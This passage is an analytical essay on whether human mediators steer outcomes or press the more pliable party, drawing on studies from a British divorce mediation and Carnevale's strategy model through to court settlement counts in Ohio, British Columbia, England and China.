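Greatbatch and Dingwall used recordings of mediation sessions because people tend to flatter themselves when they describe such meetings later. They had recordings of 45 sessions from 15 British divorce cases, handled by three mediators at one independent service. Their paper analyses about 13 minutes of one session, almost line by line.

Paul and Hazel had two children under five. Hazel had not had a job since the older one was born. Paul was self-employed with an uneven income, and had moved out to stay with his sister's family. They had agreed on custody, visits and child support with little help from the mediator, but not on what to do with the family home. Paul wanted to sell it at once so that he could buy somewhere to live. Hazel wanted to stay there with the children. Then Hazel mentioned that they owned another house, which they rented out.

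Paul planned to sell both. The mediator asked whether he could live in the rented house, instead of asking about his plan. He said that it had tenants who would be hard to remove, and that the rent paid for insurance policies. She asked whether he could get the house back if he needed it as his home, and he admitted that he could apply to a court for that. She then asked whether he would like to live there. He said he would like it empty, but he still wanted to sell it.

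She then suggested that they take one house each. Paul objected that the family home was worth much more. The mediator pointed out that Hazel's father had paid off the mortgage, which might entitle Hazel to a larger share. Hazel rejected this argument because her father had given the money to both of them. Paul then volunteered that his solicitor had said Hazel would probably get more anyway because of the children.

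When Paul complained that it was all going on forever, the mediator listed what they had agreed and proposed starting the child support and leaving the houses for later. Paul replied that he could not afford the payments while Hazel stayed in the house, and that any trouble she had running it would affect his children. The mediator answered, "you're not proposing to take their home away," which he could hardly contradict. Soon afterwards Paul said that he had nowhere of his own to live, and she told him that the rented house was worth another try. She ended the session without proposing another session.

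The mediator never explored what would happen if they sold both houses. Greatbatch and Dingwall call this selective facilitation. A mediator who does this gives the parties chances to discuss the outcome she favours but few or none to discuss the other, so she rarely has to say which she prefers.

They distinguish steering from ordinary chairing, such as keeping people to the topic, which keeps a conversation orderly without favouring a result. The same remark can both chair and steer. Near the end, the mediator offered to write a summary for the couple and their solicitors. This sounds like chairing, but only Hazel had agreed to the plan the summary would describe.

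Paul would have found it hard to complain, because the mediator could have defended almost any single remark as neutral. She had asked questions, mentioned possibilities and summarised what she took him to mean. The steering is visible only when one reads the whole exchange and notices which questions she did not ask.

Paul put the gap between the two houses at about £20,000. Suppose the family home was worth £80,000 and the rented one £60,000. Selling both and splitting the money equally would have given each of them £70,000. Under the mediator's division, Paul would have had a £60,000 house that he still needed to empty, and Hazel would have had the £80,000 home, 57% of the total. That may not have been unfair to Paul, since his own solicitor expected her to get more than half.

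The mediator backed the spouse whom most people would consider the weaker one, and arguably the children too. Greatbatch and Dingwall do not accuse her of anything unethical, and they do not claim that the couple would have reached a different outcome if she had asked about selling.

### Was she after fairness or an easy deal?

The same 13 minutes also fit the charge that mediators press whoever gives way. Hazel insisted throughout on keeping the home. Paul tended to raise obstacles instead of refusing outright, and he dropped some of them when the others pushed. He had said the tenants were difficult to get out, then agreed that he might be able to evict them. A mediator who wanted only an agreement could have decided to press Paul. One house each also looks like a neat solution, because it gives both of them somewhere to live.

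The evidence against this reading is that the mediator stuck to her idea for so long, even though Paul resisted it in several forms. Someone who wanted any deal would probably have asked Hazel at some point what she would need in order to sell. The mediator closed the session with the houses still in dispute.

Dingwall had published a clearer case a year earlier, in which another mediator from the same project was trying to get a husband to give up his claim to a protected tenancy in public housing. Dingwall showed that the mediator tried to talk one spouse out of making an offer the other would have found acceptable, and pushed the other toward different terms. She got the wife's consent, but not the husband's, to explore an option hypothetically, and immediately began to press the husband. Dingwall thought the result the mediator wanted was probably fairer than the one the couple would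 have reached without her.

A desire to reach a settlement doesn't easily explain this, because the mediator obstructed one that was within reach. She also did the opposite of pressing the pliable party, since she held back the person who was ready to make an acceptable offer and tried to sway the person who would have accepted it.

Greatbatch and Dingwall describe such open obstruction as unusual, but found that the mediators regularly pushed for some options and against others. The service's funding may have made this easier. It came mainly from government and charity grants, and the service only invited clients to contribute, so its mediators may have cared less about settling every case than mediators who depend on lawyers for bookings.

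### How common is steering?

This evidence comes from only three mediators at one service. All were experienced social workers, and social workers' ideas probably shaped British mediation more than American mediation. Greatbatch and Dingwall do not report how often the three steered, and they wanted more recordings before drawing conclusions about mediators in general.

Later British recordings show the same tension in a milder form. Smithson, Barlow and colleagues (2017), in *The moral order in family mediation*, analysed nine sessions with five couples. They note that British mediators learn to let the parties decide, but also to steer them toward a fair division and to put the children first. One mediator told a couple that it was up to them to set the agenda, then immediately added that she knew they both wanted to talk about their child. Another introduced the session as a chance to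 see whether the arrangements for the children were "the right ones." Choosing the subject is a much weaker intervention than siding with one parent. The researchers also picked extracts that illustrated competing values, so we cannot tell from these sessions how often mediators go further.

The widest set of observations comes from the United States, where Silbey and Merry watched more than 40 mediators in 175 sessions at three programmes, one of them for family conflicts over teenagers (*Mediator Settlement Strategies*, 1986). They placed the mediators on a range from bargaining, where the parties trade with the likely court outcome in mind, to something like therapy, where the parties explore their feelings. The mediators claimed authority for themselves or their programme, controlled the process and which issues were discussed, and appealed to people's commitments and feelings.

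Paul's mediator used the last two of these when she kept the sale off the table and invoked his children's home. But Silbey and Merry present them as ways of getting a settlement. Controlling the issues helps a mediator whatever her aim, so an observer can infer little about her motive from it.

Mediators' own accounts suggest that many aim for both settlement and fairness. Blakey (2021), in *The Conceptualisation of Family Mediation*, interviewed 17 family mediators in England and Wales. They generally treated settlement as the main measure of success and described their role with words like "facilitator" and "impartial." Yet they also believed they could judge the quality of a proposed settlement, and all of them took steps to correct imbalances of power. One, whom Blakey calls Jane, described facilitating as "picking and choosing what's being said" and ignoring what shouldn't be said.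 She thought she was describing neutral work, but her description is close to a definition of selective facilitation.

Mediators may steer less often outside family disputes. *Family mediation* (2010), a review of international research, reports that mediators found it easier to stay impartial about property and money than about where children should live. Paul and Hazel were arguing about property, but the mediator turned it into a question about the children's home. A mediator in a dispute over a late delivery of steel has nothing like the children's needs to appeal to, and may have no opinion about the right price.

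### Backing the quieter person

Ippolito and Pruitt (1990), in *Power Balancing in Mediation*, measured whether a mediator's help changes the result, which the close readings could not do. They transcribed and coded 73 real cases from two community dispute centres in New York State. The mediators encouraged the more passive person to take part, criticised aggressive people, and put embarrassing questions to those who argued a lot or took a firm stand on principle.

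These mediators were therefore hardest on the people who were holding out, roughly the opposite of what mediators are accused of. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the mediators' efforts to even out the imbalance did not succeed. But unequal power did not lead to unequal agreements, and women and minorities did not get unfair outcomes.

If the stronger person was not getting better terms anyway, the mediators had little to correct. That is awkward both for critics like Fiss and Bryan and for mediators who think the weaker side needs their help. But much depends on what counted as power. The mediators responded largely to people's manner, so the finding is better evidence about loud and quiet people than about rich and poor ones. Someone who shouts at a neighbour may have no more money than the neighbour and no better alternative to a deal, and a landlord who speaks softly can still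 evict a tenant.

Others would have mediators help the weaker side more openly. *The possibilities and desirability of mediator neutrality* (Mulcahy, 2001) draws on a study of community mediation to argue that insisting on neutrality can worsen existing inequalities, and raises the idea of an "ethic of partiality." The New York evidence suggests that partiality of the kind those mediators practised would have made little difference to the terms. It might matter more where one side has more money or legal knowledge, but the mediator must then correctly judge who needs help.

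### Who checks the mediator's idea of fairness?

Mediators who steer often cannot state the standard of fairness they are using, whereas a judge has to apply the law and usually give reasons that a higher court can review. For *Practice and Paradox*, Cobb and Rifkin (1991) interviewed 15 mediators and recorded more than 30 sessions at community programmes in western Massachusetts. The mediators felt they needed some standards of fairness but could not name them.

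Cobb and Rifkin's recordings suggest that a mediator's sympathies can depend on who speaks first. As *Disputing Neutrality* (Garcia, Vise and Whitaker, 2002) explains their finding, the first speaker presents themselves as in the right and the other person as in the wrong. The mediator then organises the session around the issues in that first story, and the second speaker spends her turn answering it. A mediator could therefore sincerely steer toward the outcome she thinks fair, yet think it fair because of who happened to speak first.

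Garcia and colleagues filmed a case in which this seems to have gone badly. Sheila said that she had lent her co-worker Doreen $250 and a CD player and never got them back. Doreen denied borrowing the money or having the player. Sheila fidgeted and avoided eye contact before the stories began, then spoke in a flat, mechanical voice. Doreen was calm and attentive. The mediator apparently concluded that Sheila needed help. She asked Sheila what had been going on and helped her with supportive questions. She invited Doreen to respond and to say what happened "as she sees it," and challenged her more than she challenged Sheila.

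Doreen noticed and asked why the mediator kept remarking on how stressful this was for Sheila but never asked about Doreen's stress. The mediator, who had never been accused of bias before, insisted that she was not on anyone's side. They argued about it, and the mediator ended the session.

The researchers argue that mediators usually give this kind of help without announcing it, so the other party can neither object nor correct a mistake about who needs it. They do not claim that this mediator was biased. They suggest that a mediator say openly that she will help one person who has trouble communicating. The other might agree, or might reply that he has trouble too. This seems right, but it has drawbacks. Few people would enjoy hearing a mediator tell their opponent that they need extra help, and a shrewd opponent would learn which party is easier to pressure.

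Greatbatch and Dingwall likewise accept that mediators may push for certain outcomes. They object when the pressure is hidden or the mediator is accountable to nobody for the goal she has chosen, especially when a court has sent the parties to her. Mediators' formal duties of impartiality do not rule out hidden pressure, since a mediator can pursue one outcome through a series of neutral-sounding questions.

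The mediator's steering left Paul free to refuse a plan, and he did. He told her at the end that he had several times felt a solicitor would handle things better, while Hazel, who would have liked more sessions, was afraid of what a solicitor might advise him. But refusing one plan did not get him a discussion of the other. If the mediator had said, "I think the children should stay where they are," he could have argued with her about whether a smaller house would really hurt them. Instead she just asked about the tenants again, which gave him no chance to make that argument.

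His solicitor could at least raise the sale later. Many couples in Blakey's study period had nobody to do that, because a 2012 law had cut back legal aid for family cases in England and Wales. The courts provide some outside check. One mediator in her study saw no point in helping a couple agree to something a court would not approve. Blakey found that the professional codes, too, present mediators as neutral providers of information while allowing them to evaluate a good deal. She wants the profession to admit and regulate this evaluation, which would also give a husband in Paul's position something specific to complain about.

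### Helping a tenant without choosing the outcome

Recent guidance for eviction cases tries to help the weaker party without choosing a result for them. Resolution Systems Institute, a Chicago non-profit, runs an eviction mediation programme in Kane County, Illinois, where a landlord's lawyer often faces a tenant without one. Its researchers watched sessions in the summer of 2025. *New Toolkit Helps Mediators Manage Power Imbalances Within Eviction Cases* (Wang, 2026) reports that tenants often did not understand the court process, that some fell silent under the stress, and that mediators had grown familiar with lawyers they met repeatedly.

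Wang, Shack and Henry's (2026) toolkit, *Tips for Managing Power Imbalances Between Landlord Attorneys and Tenants*, warns mediators not to take silence for consent. A tenant who answers "I don't mind" to one term after another may just want the meeting to end. The toolkit advises mediators to go through a proposal one term at a time and ask the tenant to explain it back, including what would happen if the tenant broke the agreement. Mediators should interrupt a lawyer who talks at length or a tenant who dominates the session. They should not leave it to the lawyer to question the tenant or dictate the wording. If the tenant seems afraid to speak, the mediator can meet them alone.

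Such help is unequal, but a mediator who followed this advice would have to accept a poor deal if the tenant understood it and still wanted it, which the mediator in Dingwall's earlier case would not have done.

In practice, it can be hard to separate checking that a party understands a deal from steering the outcome. Suppose a tenant owes $4,000, and the landlord's lawyer proposes that the tenant leave within 30 days and the case end there. The tenant nods. The mediator asks what will happen to the $4,000, and it turns out the landlord could still sue for it. The tenant now refuses to leave unless the landlord writes off the debt. The mediator has only checked that the tenant understood the deal, but she has cost the landlord up to $4,000, and the lawyer may feel much as Doreen did.

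Wang lists unpaid rent after a move among the subjects missing from some of these talks because lawyers keep the discussion narrow. If a mediator stays quiet about it to look neutral, the tenant is left to find out later. Some mediators in Kane County hesitated even to explain legal terms when tenants asked, because nobody had told them clearly whether they were allowed to.

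## Which side mediators press, and when

Some mediators in Kane County hesitated even to explain a legal term, while some of Florida's court mediators harshly criticized both sides' cases. Training and temperament probably account for part of that difference. The psychologist Peter Carnevale's *Strategic Choice in Mediation* (1986) looks instead at how the mediator sees the dispute and what she wants from it.

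### When a mediator presses

Carnevale's model predicts which of four strategies a mediator will use, based on two variables. The first is perceived common ground, which is how likely she thinks it is that the parties can find an agreement that is good for both. The second is how much she cares whether the parties achieve their aims.

| | Sees much common ground | Sees little common ground |
|---|---|---|
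| Values the parties' aims | Integrating | Compensating |
| Does not much value them | Inaction | Pressing |

Suppose the former employee suing his company over unpaid commission wants $100,000 and the company offers $70,000. The mediator learns that he would also like a letter saying he earned the money, and that the company wants the case closed this month. If she cares about what both parties want, she will use a strategy called integrating and suggest that the company pay $80,000 now and write the letter.

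If the parties care only about the money, the mediator has no such trade to offer. If she still wants both to be content, she can compensate them with something of her own, perhaps by waiving her $5,000 fee, but most private mediators have little else to give away.

A mediator who doesn't much mind what either side gets can let them negotiate on their own when she sees that they are close to a deal. If they look stuck, the model predicts that she will press. She might try to make the alternatives to a settlement look worse by telling the company how a jury would view an employer that withholds pay, or by warning the employee that appeals could keep him waiting for years.

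Carnevale said the choice also depends on which strategies are available, what the mediator gives up by using them, and what incentives she has. He advised people in a dispute to choose a mediator who values their aims.

This gives the charge against mediators some support, because a mediator who wants a settlement and doesn't care about its terms should press when the talks stall. But the model predicts when she will press, not which side. She could close the $30,000 gap by pressing either the company or the employee.

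Both variables describe the two parties as a pair. Conlon, Carnevale and Murnighan (1991), in *Intravention*, define the mediator's concern as the value she places on the parties' collective welfare. By that definition, a highly concerned mediator could still be content with a settlement in which one party made nearly all the concessions, as long as the parties' combined welfare was no lower than under a more even one.

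Mediators may also press because they care. *The benefits of banging your fist on the table* discusses conflicts over deeply held values, in which people are especially unwilling to compromise. When such a case looks hopeless, some mediators abandon their patient, calm approach and use more forceful tactics to save it. The lack of common ground fits the model, but a mediator who tries to save the case is not obviously indifferent to the people involved.

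### Testing the model on students

Carnevale and his colleagues tested the model in laboratory experiments published between 1988 and 1990. Participants mediated between two simulated negotiators who disagreed on three issues, and chose messages to send them from a prepared list. To make some participants care about the negotiators, the experimenters said that both were highly regarded, would evaluate the mediator's performance and would meet the mediator afterwards. They told the other participants that the negotiators were laggards and didn't mention an evaluation or a meeting.

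The results generally fitted the model. But someone who expects both parties to grade her may go easy on them to protect her own reputation, rather than because she cares how they do.

The 1988 experiment also varied the deadline. *From the Field to the Laboratory* (Putnam, Olekalns and colleagues, 2020), a review of Carnevale's career, reports that as the deadline approached, the mediators relied less on integrating and inaction and more on pressing and compensating.

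Conlon, Carnevale and Murnighan changed the design to make concern depend on payment. They asked 222 business students to help the managers of a New York office and a Boston office agree on three issues, such as the length of service required for promotion. The managers were really computer programs. Each issue had nine possible outcomes, lettered A to I. If the managers met in the middle on all three issues, each got 120 points. If each won the issue that mattered most to him and they met in the middle on the third, each got 160.

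Some students earned more lottery tickets the better the two managers did together. Others got a fixed number of tickets for any agreement, which gave them much the same incentive as being judged by their settlement rate.

The clearest test of the model comes from the students who had no stake in the terms and no power to impose them. When the managers were conceding quickly, the students who were paid for any agreement mostly left them alone, and inaction made up 51% of their messages (counting rounds in which they sent nothing). When the managers were barely conceding, 30% of these students' messages pressed them, compared with about 16 to 20% in the other three conditions. That pattern seems to fit the model. But when the managers were barely conceding, these students tried to solve the problem about as often as they pressed, and the researchers did not find that pressing significantly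 exceeded the other strategies. With 13 or 14 students in each condition, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Unlike participants in the earlier experiments, the students could also write their own messages. When they picked from the prepared list, they chose problem-solving messages about twice as often as pressing ones, by 370 to 181. When they wrote their own, they sent more pressing messages than problem-solving ones, by 100 to 71. One pressing message read, "Dropping down one letter won't do it!" The earlier experiments may therefore have made mediators look gentler than they would have been if they could write their own messages.

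About half of the 222 students could impose an outcome, and those students pressed more than the others. Conlon and colleagues cite a similar result from a 1987 field experiment by McGillicuddy, Welton and Pruitt at a community mediation centre. Mediators who would decide the case if the talks failed were more forceful than those who could only mediate. Their disputants were also less hostile and did more to solve the problem, presumably because they wanted to impress the person who might rule on it.

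None of this shows which side a mediator would choose to press. The New York and Boston programs made matching concessions at each step, so neither manager was more pliable than the other. Because the students were able to write to each manager separately, researchers could repeat the experiment with one program that concedes quickly and another that hardly concedes, and count the messages pressing each one to settle.

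### Stubborn negotiators in labour disputes

If pressing works best on people who refuse to move, a mediator who wants settlements has a reason to press the stubborn side. Posthuma, Dworkin and Swift (2002), in *Mediator Tactics and Sources of Conflict*, looked for this in bargaining between public-sector unions and employers such as cities and school districts in one American state. They sent 522 negotiators from both sides a survey asking what the mediator had done. About two months later, they asked those who had identified themselves what had stood in the way of a deal and how the dispute had turned out. In total, 149 people answered both surveys.

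They measured pressure by asking whether the mediator had tried to change the negotiator's expectations, pushed for compromises or called the negotiator's positions unrealistic. On its own, pressure had no clear relationship with settlement. It was associated with better results when inflexibility was an obstacle, such as when a stubborn person was involved or somebody was holding out for what a neighbouring district had agreed.

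This is weak evidence that pressure works on inflexible parties. The result was significant only at the 10% level. The researchers tested 15 combinations of tactic and obstacle, so one or two would probably have reached that level by chance, although they had predicted this one. They also acknowledge that the data cannot show that the pressure caused the settlements.

They found a stronger relationship in the other direction for "discussing alternatives", which went with worse results when someone was inflexible. But that measure included pointing out the costs of disagreement, which is also a way of pressing. A stubborn negotiator may respond differently to "your position is unrealistic" and "think what a strike would cost you."

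In the same survey, management and union negotiators reported similar amounts of pressure from mediators. Pressure also had almost no correlation with inflexibility (0.01), so these mediators pressed neither harder nor softer in disputes where somebody would not budge. But the survey did not record which side was inflexible, so a mediator who pressed the stubborn side and one who gave up on it and pressed the other could have produced the same answers.

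### Watching 62 civil cases

Wall and Chan-Serafin could compare the two sides directly because an observer accompanied the mediator through every phase of the 62 civil mediations they describe in The Jury Expert. The mediators, 21 lawyers and eight judges in two cities, had handled an average of about 600 cases each. The observers wrote down what the mediator and both sides said, the demands, and the result, and trained researchers then coded the statements.

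More than half of the cases settled, but the rate varied with the type of case. It was 89% for liability claims such as falls on business premises, 75% for medical malpractice and 69% for motor accidents. Half of the employment cases settled, as did 10% of the contract cases.

As the researchers had expected, mediators pressed people who aimed high, whichever side they were on. In one case, a truck had hit a car head-on and severely injured the driver and his child. The mediator guessed that a father in this position would ask for a lot and concede little, so he looked up court awards in similar cases beforehand. When the father demanded $600,000 and barely lowered his demand, the mediator told him that courts had awarded much less.

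They had also expected mediators to press harder whenever the talks were failing, but this was wrong. In some of the cases that failed, the plaintiff opened with a demand that the mediator thought excessive, and the mediator pressed hard without getting a settlement. In others, mostly employment and contract disputes, mediators pressed very little. They got stuck or lost patience and told the parties just to exchange numbers. These cases fit poorly with Carnevale's model, which predicts that a mediator will press or compensate when she sees little common ground.

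Wall and Chan-Serafin detected no effect of this on whether cases settled, but the mediators did affect how the parties behaved in 35 of the cases. Even in those cases, the mediators were sometimes reacting to a plaintiff or defendant who was directing the mediation.

### Do they press whoever demands most?

The 62 cases support this claim fairly well. The mediators pressed both plaintiffs and defendants who voiced high goals, roughly as defenders of settlement-minded mediation say mediators should.

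But whether a goal is high depends on what the mediator thinks the case is worth. If a claim is worth $50,000, a plaintiff who asks for $100,000 and a defendant who offers nothing are both off by $50,000. The plaintiff sounds greedier because he has named a large figure. A mediator who responds to how ambitious people sound could therefore press the plaintiff harder without noticing that the defendant is just as unrealistic.

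It is hard to tell whether this happened. Jeri Kagel, a trial consultant, complained in a reply to the article that it did not explain who decided what counted as an aggressive tactic or a low concession.

### Do they press whoever concedes most?

The mediators in the 62 cases pressed plaintiffs harder than defendants, which Wall and Chan-Serafin attribute to a chicken-and-egg cycle. Plaintiffs usually concede more than defendants. Over the years mediators come to expect this, so they put more pressure on the next plaintiff, who then concedes more.

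This is the closest anyone has come to observing the habit that critics complain about. The cycle could continue even if plaintiffs were no more pliable than defendants. Suppose each side would concede $5,000 for every hour of pressure. A mediator who expects more from plaintiffs spends two hours with the plaintiff and one with the defendant, so the plaintiff concedes $10,000 and the defendant $5,000. She has now seen another plaintiff concede twice as much as the defendant. She would discover her mistake only by comparing what each side conceded per hour, which few mediators are likely to do.

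Kagel offered a more innocent explanation. Plaintiffs usually name the first figure and can start as high as they like, while a defendant who stays silent effectively starts at zero. The injured man in the car accident case came down by over $1.1 million largely because he had started so high. Mediators may therefore press plaintiffs harder only because plaintiffs open with high demands. Ruling this out would require comparing plaintiffs and defendants whose positions were equally unrealistic, and Wall and Chan-Serafin report no such comparison in their article.

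Defendants may also be harder to move for reasons unrelated to the mediator. Paul Scoptur, a trial lawyer who also replied, writes that the defence arrives with a limit that an adjuster or claims committee has already set, give or take 10 or 20%. Mediators have often agreed with him and still failed to move the adjuster. In one of his cases, the defence offered $1.5 million at mediation and paid $2 million shortly before trial, although the facts had not changed. If most defendants are like this, a mediator will find the plaintiff easier to move because the plaintiff can decide that day.

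The extra pressure could have cost plaintiffs money even if it had no effect on whether cases settled. In the earlier example of David and Goliath, the mediator could get a settlement by persuading either man, but the amount differed by about $25,000 depending on which one she persuaded. Pressing one side can also backfire. Melissa Gomez, a jury consultant, has found that people subjected to aggressive tactics may decide the mediator is biased and stop listening.

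There is good evidence that these 29 mediators pressed plaintiffs harder and expected more from them, but much less evidence that mediators work out which of two particular people is more pliable and then press that person.

### Do they press whoever is weaker?

Most of the direct evidence is against the idea that mediators press the more pliable party. In *Organizational mediators siding with or against the powerful party?* (1994), Laskewitz, van de Vliert and De Dreu gave a written case to 107 personnel managers, who often have to mediate at work, and 99 students training for management. They varied how much power one disputant had over the other, how legitimate each one's position was, and how far each could punish or reward the mediator. The managers sided with the less powerful disputant. They also tended to favour whoever they thought had the more legitimate position.

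But the managers sided with the weaker disputant more readily when both disputants were equally able to punish or reward the mediator than when the stronger one was better able to do so. For example, a personnel manager mediating between a clerk and a department head may side with the clerk if neither can affect her career, but be less willing to if the department head has a say in her promotion. A lawyer or insurer who regularly hires mediators has similar power over a private mediator.

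Studies of actual sessions show something similar, which matters because people may be braver on a questionnaire than in a real dispute. *Dialogical power negotiations in conflict mediation* (2019), an analysis of dialogue in workplace mediations, describes mediators subordinating the dominant party. The community mediators Ippolito and Pruitt studied likewise criticised aggressive people and encouraged passive ones. In both studies, though, the mediators may have been reacting to a person's manner rather than to real weakness.

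Honeyman sorts mediators' biases by source. Some are personal, as when a mediator likes one of the negotiators or shares their outlook, and Honeyman recommends that mediators disclose any friendship or past association. Other biases come from whoever appointed the mediator. He imagines the United Nations sending a mediator, Ibsen, to deal with a border clash in which country Y has taken a village from country X. The president of X fears that Ibsen will want X to give up the village, since the UN is not going to send troops to recover it. The prime minister of Y fears that Ibsen will leak information to the press and bring international pressure on Y to return it. Each leader expects his own country to be pressed, although Ibsen has no preference, and neither will tell Ibsen the least he would accept. The parties' complaints are therefore poor evidence of whom a mediator is pressing, and a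 mediator in Ibsen's position may not know which side is weaker.

Honeyman thinks the remaining biases come from the process itself. In his account, the weaker party makes its gains early and comes under pressure at what he calls "crunch" time. The laboratory mediators also pressed more as the deadline approached. If both patterns hold, mediators could help the weaker party for most of the day and still press that party hardest in the last hour. Kagel noted that Wall and Chan-Serafin did not say at what stage the mediators they watched had used their tactics, so the 62 cases do not show whether this happens.

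The people under most pressure may also be a faction within one of the parties. Honeyman argues that mediation favours moderates over radicals, partly because bargaining yields only limited concessions, which suits people who want gradual change. He thinks minority factions in general also lose out, because a deal needs a majority on both sides. The mediator and a dissident group's own allies can both push the group to accept. Its first real chance to affect the result may come when the members vote on the agreement. Honeyman says such groups have helped to defeat agreements in bodies ranging from local unions to the US Senate.

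The claim that mediators press the weaker party looks wrong as a general rule. It is more plausible in the last hours of a mediation, or when the stronger party can affect the mediator's career. The power to wreck the talks may also protect a party from pressure better than wealth does. Honeyman warns that a mediator who catches such a party bargaining in bad faith may end up covering for it, because exposing the bad faith could end the negotiations.

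## Whether settlement targets make mediators press harder

If mediators press the more pliable party because their settlements are counted, we would expect them to press harder where the count matters more. American and English courts have counted settlements for decades, Chinese courts have set settlement quotas for their judges, and some websites now advertise how many disputes they resolve without a human mediator. None of them did this to test the idea, so the evidence is patchy.

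### Why courts count settlements

American courts took up mediation largely to save time and money. *Bringing Transparency and Accountability (with a Dash of Competition)* (Welsh, 2020) dates the first federal programmes to the late 1970s. A 1990 law told federal trial courts to draw up plans for reducing cost and delay. It suggested mediation and similar procedures as one way to do this, and offered money as encouragement. In 1998 Congress required every federal trial court to have a programme.

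A court that adopts mediation to reduce its caseload will want to know how many cases mediation has settled, and it usually relies on the mediator to report this. In the nine Ohio courts studied in Wissler's *Court-Connected Mediation in General Civil Cases* (2002), mediators told the court whether each case had settled but not what anyone had said. A judge could therefore know which mediators settled cases without knowing how they did it.

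Funding and work can depend on whether cases settle. Wissler notes that legislatures use settlement as a major criterion in deciding whether to fund court programmes. Most federal courts that offer mediation rely on a list of approved private mediators, whom the parties usually pay. Lawyers choosing from the list may well go by a mediator's reputation for settling cases.

Still, "target" may be too strong a word for most American courts. For *But Is It Good* (2021), the law professor Nancy Welsh went through the public reports of every state court system and found only 13 that mentioned settlements or voluntary dismissals as a way for cases to end. Georgia and Idaho published no figures on civil cases. Michigan put settlements in the same category as defaults and uncontested cases. Courts may keep figures they don't publish, but few American mediators can have a public quota to meet.

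### What counts as settled

A court's settlement rate depends on which settlements and which cases it chooses to count. Vidal, Kaasa and Harmon (2019) followed 4,083 civil cases that a court in Washington, DC, had assigned to mediation. According to the summary in Resolution Systems Institute's *General Civil*, 45% settled before the mediation, 12% at it and 21% afterwards. The court could truthfully report a settlement rate of 12% by counting only settlements at the mediation, or 78% by counting them all. It could also leave out the cases that never reached a session, which were more than half, and report that 29% of the rest settled at the session.

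How a court counts settlements could change what a mediator does. If it counts every settlement before trial, she can send the parties home to think and still get credit when they settle a month later. If it counts only deals made at the session, she gets credit only if they settle before it ends.

British Columbia's small claims programme used a particularly strict definition of settlement. Vander Veen and Mallard (2012) analysed 4,327 of its cases in *Three Years of Court-Connected Small Claims Mediations*. A case counted as settled only if the parties completed an official agreement, Form 25, at the end of a single two-hour session. If they agreed at the session but recorded the terms another way, or settled the following week, the programme counted the mediation as a failure.

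By this definition, 49% of the cases settled. Vander Veen and Mallard believed the true figure was higher, because many cases settle within weeks of a mediation. But outside evaluators using a looser method put it only "closer to 50%", so the strict definition seems to have made little difference to the total. It could still affect how hard a mediator presses during the session. If the parties are $300 apart with ten minutes left, she has a reason to push for a signature that she wouldn't have if a deal next Tuesday also counted.

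The number of cases that never reach a mediator also matters. In England, 19,536 small claims settled through mediation between August 2024 and August 2025. *Mediation* (Sackman, 2026), a justice minister's written answer to Parliament, gives the settlement rate as about 35% of the 56,268 mediations that took place, although the courts had referred 81,206 cases. *A nudge to mediate* (Kluwer Mediation Blog, 2023) offers a much smaller Scottish service as a benchmark for England. In 2022, that service received 314 referrals, mediated 167 of them and settled 75% of those it mediated.

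| Programme | Settled at mediation, as a share of cases referred | Settled at mediation, as a share of cases mediated |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, DC, civil cases | 12% | 29% |
| England, small claims, 2024–25 | 24% | 35% |
| Scottish service, 2022 | 40% | 75% |

The Scottish service does better on both measures, but its lead over England shrinks from 40 points to 16 when the comparison includes everyone the courts sent to mediation.

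A programme can also raise its settlement rate by choosing easier cases. In British Columbia, between 57% and 65% of claims up to $5,000 settled, compared with 33% of claims for exactly $25,000, the most a small claims court could award. Many of the claimants seeking $25,000 had probably given up part of a larger claim to stay within the limit. Vander Veen and Mallard calculated that refusing claims above $15,000 would have raised the overall rate from 49% to 54% without mediators doing anything differently.

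### Same count, different mediators

The British Columbia mediators had little personal reason to press for settlements. The programme paid them by the case and assigned cases to whoever was available nearby, so a high settlement rate did not bring in more work. Yet among mediators with at least 45 cases, settlement rates ranged from 28% to 73%.

Some of that spread is luck, since a mediator with 45 cases and a true rate of 49% could easily land 15 points higher or lower by chance. The mediator's identity predicted settlement better than anything else in the study, but it explained only about 7% of the variation. Vander Veen and Mallard suspect that the mediator's style explains this effect. Mediators can differ a good deal in how often they settle cases, even when they have no obvious reward for settling them.

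Observers sat in on 86 of the sessions. Of the observed cases, 53% settled, compared with 49% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. If mediators had been getting agreements by methods they preferred to hide, they might have got fewer with someone watching.

Wissler's Ohio study is more useful here because it includes data on pressure. Across the nine courts, 45% of mediated cases settled in full. Only five of the courts asked parties whether the mediator had pressured them to accept a settlement, and 80% of those parties said no. They usually filled in the questionnaire before leaving the courthouse, so the figure doesn't reflect later regrets.

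Parties who settled reported more pressure than those who didn't. The pressure may have produced the settlements, or mediators may push hardest when a deal is close. In the second case, being close to a deal would explain both the pressure and the settlement.

Mediators recommended a particular settlement in 28% of cases. Those cases were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to settle, but the parties felt more pressured and thought the process less fair. When mediators gave an opinion on the merits of the case, settlement rose by only about nine points, but parties felt no more pressured and thought the process fairer. A mediator who cared only about her settlement rate would therefore be tempted to recommend a particular settlement, even though parties mind this more than an opinion on the merits. The gap between the two sides' opening positions, which she can't control, mattered more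 than either.

It is much less clear that counting settlements made any mediator press harder. One Ohio mediator recommended a settlement and gave an opinion on the case 88% of the time, while another did so less than 3% of the time. Both had to tell a court whether their cases settled. One court may have cared about this more than the other, but temperament and training seem more likely to explain such a large gap.

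In her 2001 article on court mediation, Welsh offered another explanation for pressure. She argued that mediation in ordinary lawsuits had come to look like the bargaining lawyers already did, with lawyers doing most of the talking and choosing mediators for their ability to value a case. If so, a court that stopped counting settlements might see little change, because the same lawyers would keep hiring the same mediators.

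The experiment by Conlon and colleagues is still the most direct test of a reward for agreement. It gave only weak evidence that students who were paid for any agreement pressed more.

A settlement target might also affect people without lawyers more than others. In British Columbia, 72% of mediators settled more of their cases when no lawyer attended, though the difference was statistically clear for only five of them, and the cases without lawyers tended to be smaller and simpler. In Ohio, parties who did more of the talking themselves felt more pressured by the mediator, and those whose lawyers did more of it felt less pressured. A mediator who wanted to raise her settlement rate would have reason to prefer parties who came without a lawyer.

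### China's quotas

Carl Minzner (2011), in *China's Turn Against Law*, describes how Chinese leaders, worried about protests and petitions, pushed the courts away from judgments and back toward mediation in the 2000s. Courts set targets for the share of civil cases that judges closed without a ruling and used the results in judges' appraisals. Chinese judges therefore had a far more personal reason to want a settlement than the mediators in Ohio or British Columbia.

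*In the Name of Harmony* (2013), by Xin He and Kwai Hang Ng, draws on first-hand records of mediation in Chinese courts. It found that judges pressed parties to settle and were so intent on agreement that they passed over wives' accounts of domestic violence.

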